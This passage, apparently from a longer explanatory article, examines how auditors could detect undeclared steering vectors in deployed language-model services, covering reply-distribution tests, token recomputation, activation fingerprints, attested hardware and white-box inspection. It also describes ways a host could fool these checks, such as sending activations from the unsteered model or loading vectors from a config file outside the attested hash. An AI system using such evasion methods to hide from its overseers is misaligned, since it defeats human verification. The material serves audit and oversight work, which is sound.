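The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it sounds. SipIt assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, so at the first position it can vary only one token and has about a hundred thousand candidates. Longer prompts could produce vastly more activations. Nobody can search all of those prompts, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, so the case depends mainly on the proof.

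### What the theorem means for an audit

The theorem is about exact real numbers, which computers don't store. At 16 bits per number, an activation of 4,096 numbers can take at most $2^{65,536}$ values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens provides about 17 bits per token, so there are more 3,900-token prompts than possible activations at a position. Counting therefore can't rule out that some long prompt produces exactly the steered activation, but it doesn't show that one does, and finding it would be hopeless. Mishra and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, though they got similar experimental results with a 4-bit version of the Llama model. They also leave open how close a prompt can come to the steered activation without matching it.

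The auditor cares more about refund promises than about activations. Many different activations lead to the same next token, so a prompted model and a steered one could write the same replies at the same rates without ever sharing an internal state. The theorem therefore doesn't show that steering produces behavior that no prompt could.

An auditor can also test the live service. The vector is on when the company's assistant replies, so its replies are samples of steered behavior.

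Prompt tests of the unsteered model don't cover the steered one. In the earlier example, the model promised refunds in 2% of replies without the prompt or the vector, and in 6% with the vector alone. An auditor who sends 10,000 emails to the unsteered copy will get a very precise estimate of the 2% rate, but sending more won't reveal the 6% rate. The auditor also can't argue that sufficiently varied prompts must eventually reach every state that the vector could.

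Mishra and colleagues stress that when a researcher gets a model to misbehave by steering it, that doesn't show that a customer could do the same with a prompt. They want evaluations to report steering and prompting results separately.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

Some near matches exist, because steering can be made to follow a prompt closely. In *Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026), Heyman and Vandeputte measured an instruction's effect inside a model by running the same reply through it with and without the instruction and subtracting the activations at each token. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and places where the reply could easily have continued differently, and almost none at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token.

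Their method keeps a single direction $z$ at each layer but lets the strength depend on the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

They trained $w$, $b$ and $z$ to bring the steered activations close to the prompted ones. They then scored how strongly replies showed three character traits, including sycophancy, with every method set to the same level of coherence as the prompt:

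| Model | Ordinary vector, one layer | Token-specific steering, all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Part of the improvement comes from steering at every layer, since constant steering at all layers also did well. Still, for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the imitation's activations from layer 10 onward were closer to the prompted activations than those from a differently worded prompt with the same purpose.

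The steering vector did worse on IFEval, a test of formatting instructions. The version trained to copy activations followed 48.8% to 71.3% of the instructions, depending on the model, and the prompt beat it on all four models. The largest gap was on Phi-3-mini, where the vector followed 48.8% and the prompt 72.5%. A version trained on the right replies instead did better, but it beat the prompt only on Gemma-2-2B. Five of the twelve instruction types include details such as "in 3 sections", which a fixed direction cannot represent. Without those five, the version trained on replies beat the prompt on three of the four models. But for several instruction types, training barely brought the activations closer to their targets.

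If the company replaced "be warm and brief" with this kind of steering, the auditor might not notice a change in the replies. A prompt that says "apologize once, unless the customer reports an injury" would be much harder to imitate, and the steered assistant could easily miss the exception. Tests of the prompted assistant would not reveal that failure. The experiments also show only that steering can approximate some prompts, not that every useful vector has a prompt with a similar effect.

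### Checking that the declared system is the one that runs

Servers can unintentionally depart from their specification. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. Several methods can detect such departures, and an undeclared steering vector is also a departure from the specification.

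The least demanding method compares two collections of replies. The auditor sends the same messages to the service and to a trusted copy running the declared prompt. One test that Karvonen and colleagues describe uses a similarity measure $k$, which counts the positions where two replies have the same character or token. If $a$ and $a'$ are replies from the trusted copy, and $b$ and $b'$ are replies from the service, it estimates

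$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

One test measures the difference between replies from the service and replies from a trusted copy of the model. The measure is zero if both sources produce the same distribution of replies, and it rises when replies resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source. A second test draws one reply from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks them by how likely their tokens are under the copy. If the two systems are the same, the service's reply should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

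Either test should reveal an undeclared vector if it changes the replies to the test messages often enough. A weak vector would take many samples to detect, and a vector that switches on only for threats of legal action would stay hidden unless the test messages included such threats.

Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, gets more out of each reply by removing the randomness. Much serving software samples a token by adding a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to each token's score $z_i$ and picking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed. If the auditor knows the seed, the complete prompt and the model, the auditor can recompute which token $\hat t$ should have won and compare it with the token $t^*$ that the service returned:

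$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Suppose that, with $T = 1$, "sorry" has a score of 5.0 and a random draw of 0.2, while "thanks" has a score of 4.6 and a random draw of 0.5. The totals are 5.2 and 5.1, so the service should return "sorry". If a hidden vector raises the score of "thanks" by 0.3, the service returns "thanks", and the auditor records the gap between the original totals, $\delta = 0.1$. One such gap proves nothing, because rounding differences between hardware can also cause one. But honest servers returned the expected token more than 98% of the time, so repeated gaps quickly become evidence that something is wrong.

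On Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, the method could tell a server using 4-bit weights from an honest one almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the test allowed for honest servers running on several kinds of hardware, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the largest model.

The tests did not include steering vectors. A vector strong enough to change the house style would probably be detectable, since it has to change which words the model picks. The method would show only that the outputs don't match the declared system, and a line missing from the prompt could cause the same mismatch. Recomputing the outputs also requires the weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to do it or give the auditor a way to do it. If a service allows a temperature of zero, the auditor doesn't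 need the seed, because the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The house-style company could use the method to check whether a host of an open-weight model is steering it without disclosing it.

A related method, Activation-DiFR, has the server send a compressed copy of its activations with each reply, and the auditor recomputes them from the text. It detected 4-bit weights with just two tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a match proves only that the activations fit the text, not that the model generated the text as declared. A host could write a reply with the steering vector on, run the finished reply through the unsteered model and send those activations. They argue that this makes little economic sense for a host using lower-precision weights, who would have to run the full model anyway. That deterrent is much weaker for a host hiding a steering vector, who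 isn't trying to save computing power.

A cryptographic proof could in principle show that the server carried out the declared computation. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about six days for a 200-token email.

Attested hardware is far faster. A protected processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs it with a key that the operator can't read, and the auditor checks the signature and the hash. This establishes which program started but not what it does, so someone still has to inspect the program. If the hash also covers the weights, folding a vector into them changes the hash. But if the approved program accepts vectors from a configuration file or a request, a company can add one later without changing the hash. To prevent this, the attestation must also cover those inputs, or the program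 must have no way to accept them.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Would it reveal an undeclared vector? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | A trusted copy with the declared prompt | Yes, if the vector changes enough of the tested replies |
| Recomputing tokens | Weights, full prompt, and the seed or a temperature of zero | Probably, and with fewer replies |
| Activation fingerprints | Weights, full prompt and the server's fingerprints | Only if the host computes them honestly |
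| Attested hardware | Signed hashes and the software's source code | Only if the hashes cover every way to add one |

### Inspecting the serving system

An auditor with white-box access to the servers can identify the cause of a mismatch by running the same tokens through the server and a clean copy of the base model, then comparing the activations layer by layer. If the only difference is a vector added at layer 16, the activations match before that layer, apart from rounding, and differ there by $c\,v$ at every steered position. An undeclared prompt would instead change the activations at the customer's tokens from the first layer onward, through attention, by amounts that vary from token to token.

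This works even if the company doesn't disclose the vector or has folded it into a bias. But it applies only to the machines and requests the auditor examines, so surprise checks or regular recomputing of tokens would still be useful.

Casper and colleagues argue more broadly for white-box audits. Black-box tests can find an input that triggers a failure, but no finite number of tests can show that no such input exists. They also don't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately, such as the model and its output filter. Explanations of behavior based only on inputs and outputs are often misleading.

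Their example concerns sycophancy toward a user's politics. With text access, an auditor can only collect replies and look for pandering. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect whether the user said they were liberal or conservative. If no classifier can tell, that is much stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. (A classifier that can tell would not prove that the model panders.)

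Companies object that auditors could leak the weights or trade secrets, and that leaked weights could help people misuse the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also cites the lower risk of black-box access as a reason to prefer it where it is enough. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. An auditor could write tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. An auditor who needs full access could work at the developer's offices, much as over 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from each other.

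Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of the weights is probably harmless to share, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a process in which companies can object to particular requests and someone else decides. An auditor looking for a steering vector needs fairly little access, only activations from a limited set of test messages and a switch that sets $c$ to zero. The activations may contain information from customers' emails, so the auditor should use invented emails.

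### Steering as the auditor's instrument

An auditor can also use a steering vector to test a model that nobody else is steering. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested whether models' decisions depend on gender or race. In one task, a model judged whether each of 1,000 loan applicants was a good or bad credit risk. A black-box audit would change the stated gender in each profile and compare the answers. Their method removes the stated gender and changes how strongly the model represents gender internally:

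$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v, \qquad \rho = (h - \bar h_0)\cdot \hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar h_0$ is the average activation for neutral texts. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat v$ removes any gender signal already in the profile, such as one from a job title. The auditor then sets $\lambda$ to 11 values between −1 (masculine) and 1 (feminine) and fits a line to the model's answers. A slope near zero means the decision hardly depends on the concept.

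In the table, a negative score means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men. The name test used only names given almost entirely to one sex.

| Model | Stated gender | Names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The steering score is a slope and the other scores are gaps between groups, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable. The Llama result is still useful. Llama looked nearly neutral when the stated gender changed, but steering suggested it wasn't, and the test with names then confirmed a gap that appears with ordinary text.

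The results on race are harder to interpret. The models decided whether to convict a defendant based on one sample of the defendant's speech or writing. Steering toward the model's representation of black speakers raised the conviction rate in all four models. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four convicted black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points. For Saul-7B, a legal model, the steering score was 19.66 with a vector from one dataset and 4.62 with one from another, partly because the vectors came from different layers. That fourfold difference is too large for a compliance threshold, although Cyberey and colleagues fairly call their method more robust because its two vectors never pointed in clearly opposite directions.

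Under Mishra and colleagues' theorem, a steered state almost surely matches no applicant's profile, so a steep slope shows that the decision can depend on gender but doesn't show that the model has treated any real applicant differently. An auditor should therefore also test the model with ordinary text, as Cyberey and colleagues did with names. The auditor's vector needs checks like those in SteerCheck, because it may represent more than the concept it is labeled with. If the company steers its own model, the auditor should run the test with the company's vector applied.

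### The access auditors get now

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found that the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had relied only on black-box access and limited documents such as model cards. Black-box access was still typical in 2026. The disclosure rules in M-26-04 and the EU's code of practice can give officials the text of a prompt, but those rules don't let them inspect the servers that are supposed to run it.

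In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. But an embedded evaluator who can only use a chat window still has only text access. To rule out an undeclared steering vector, the evaluator would need to compare activations from the production servers with those of a clean model, or recompute tokens from real traffic.

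The pledges also cover only developers, not the operators who build on their models. If the house-style company steers an open-weight model on its own servers, evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI won't see the vector. The consumer agency's auditor would have to get access from the company itself.
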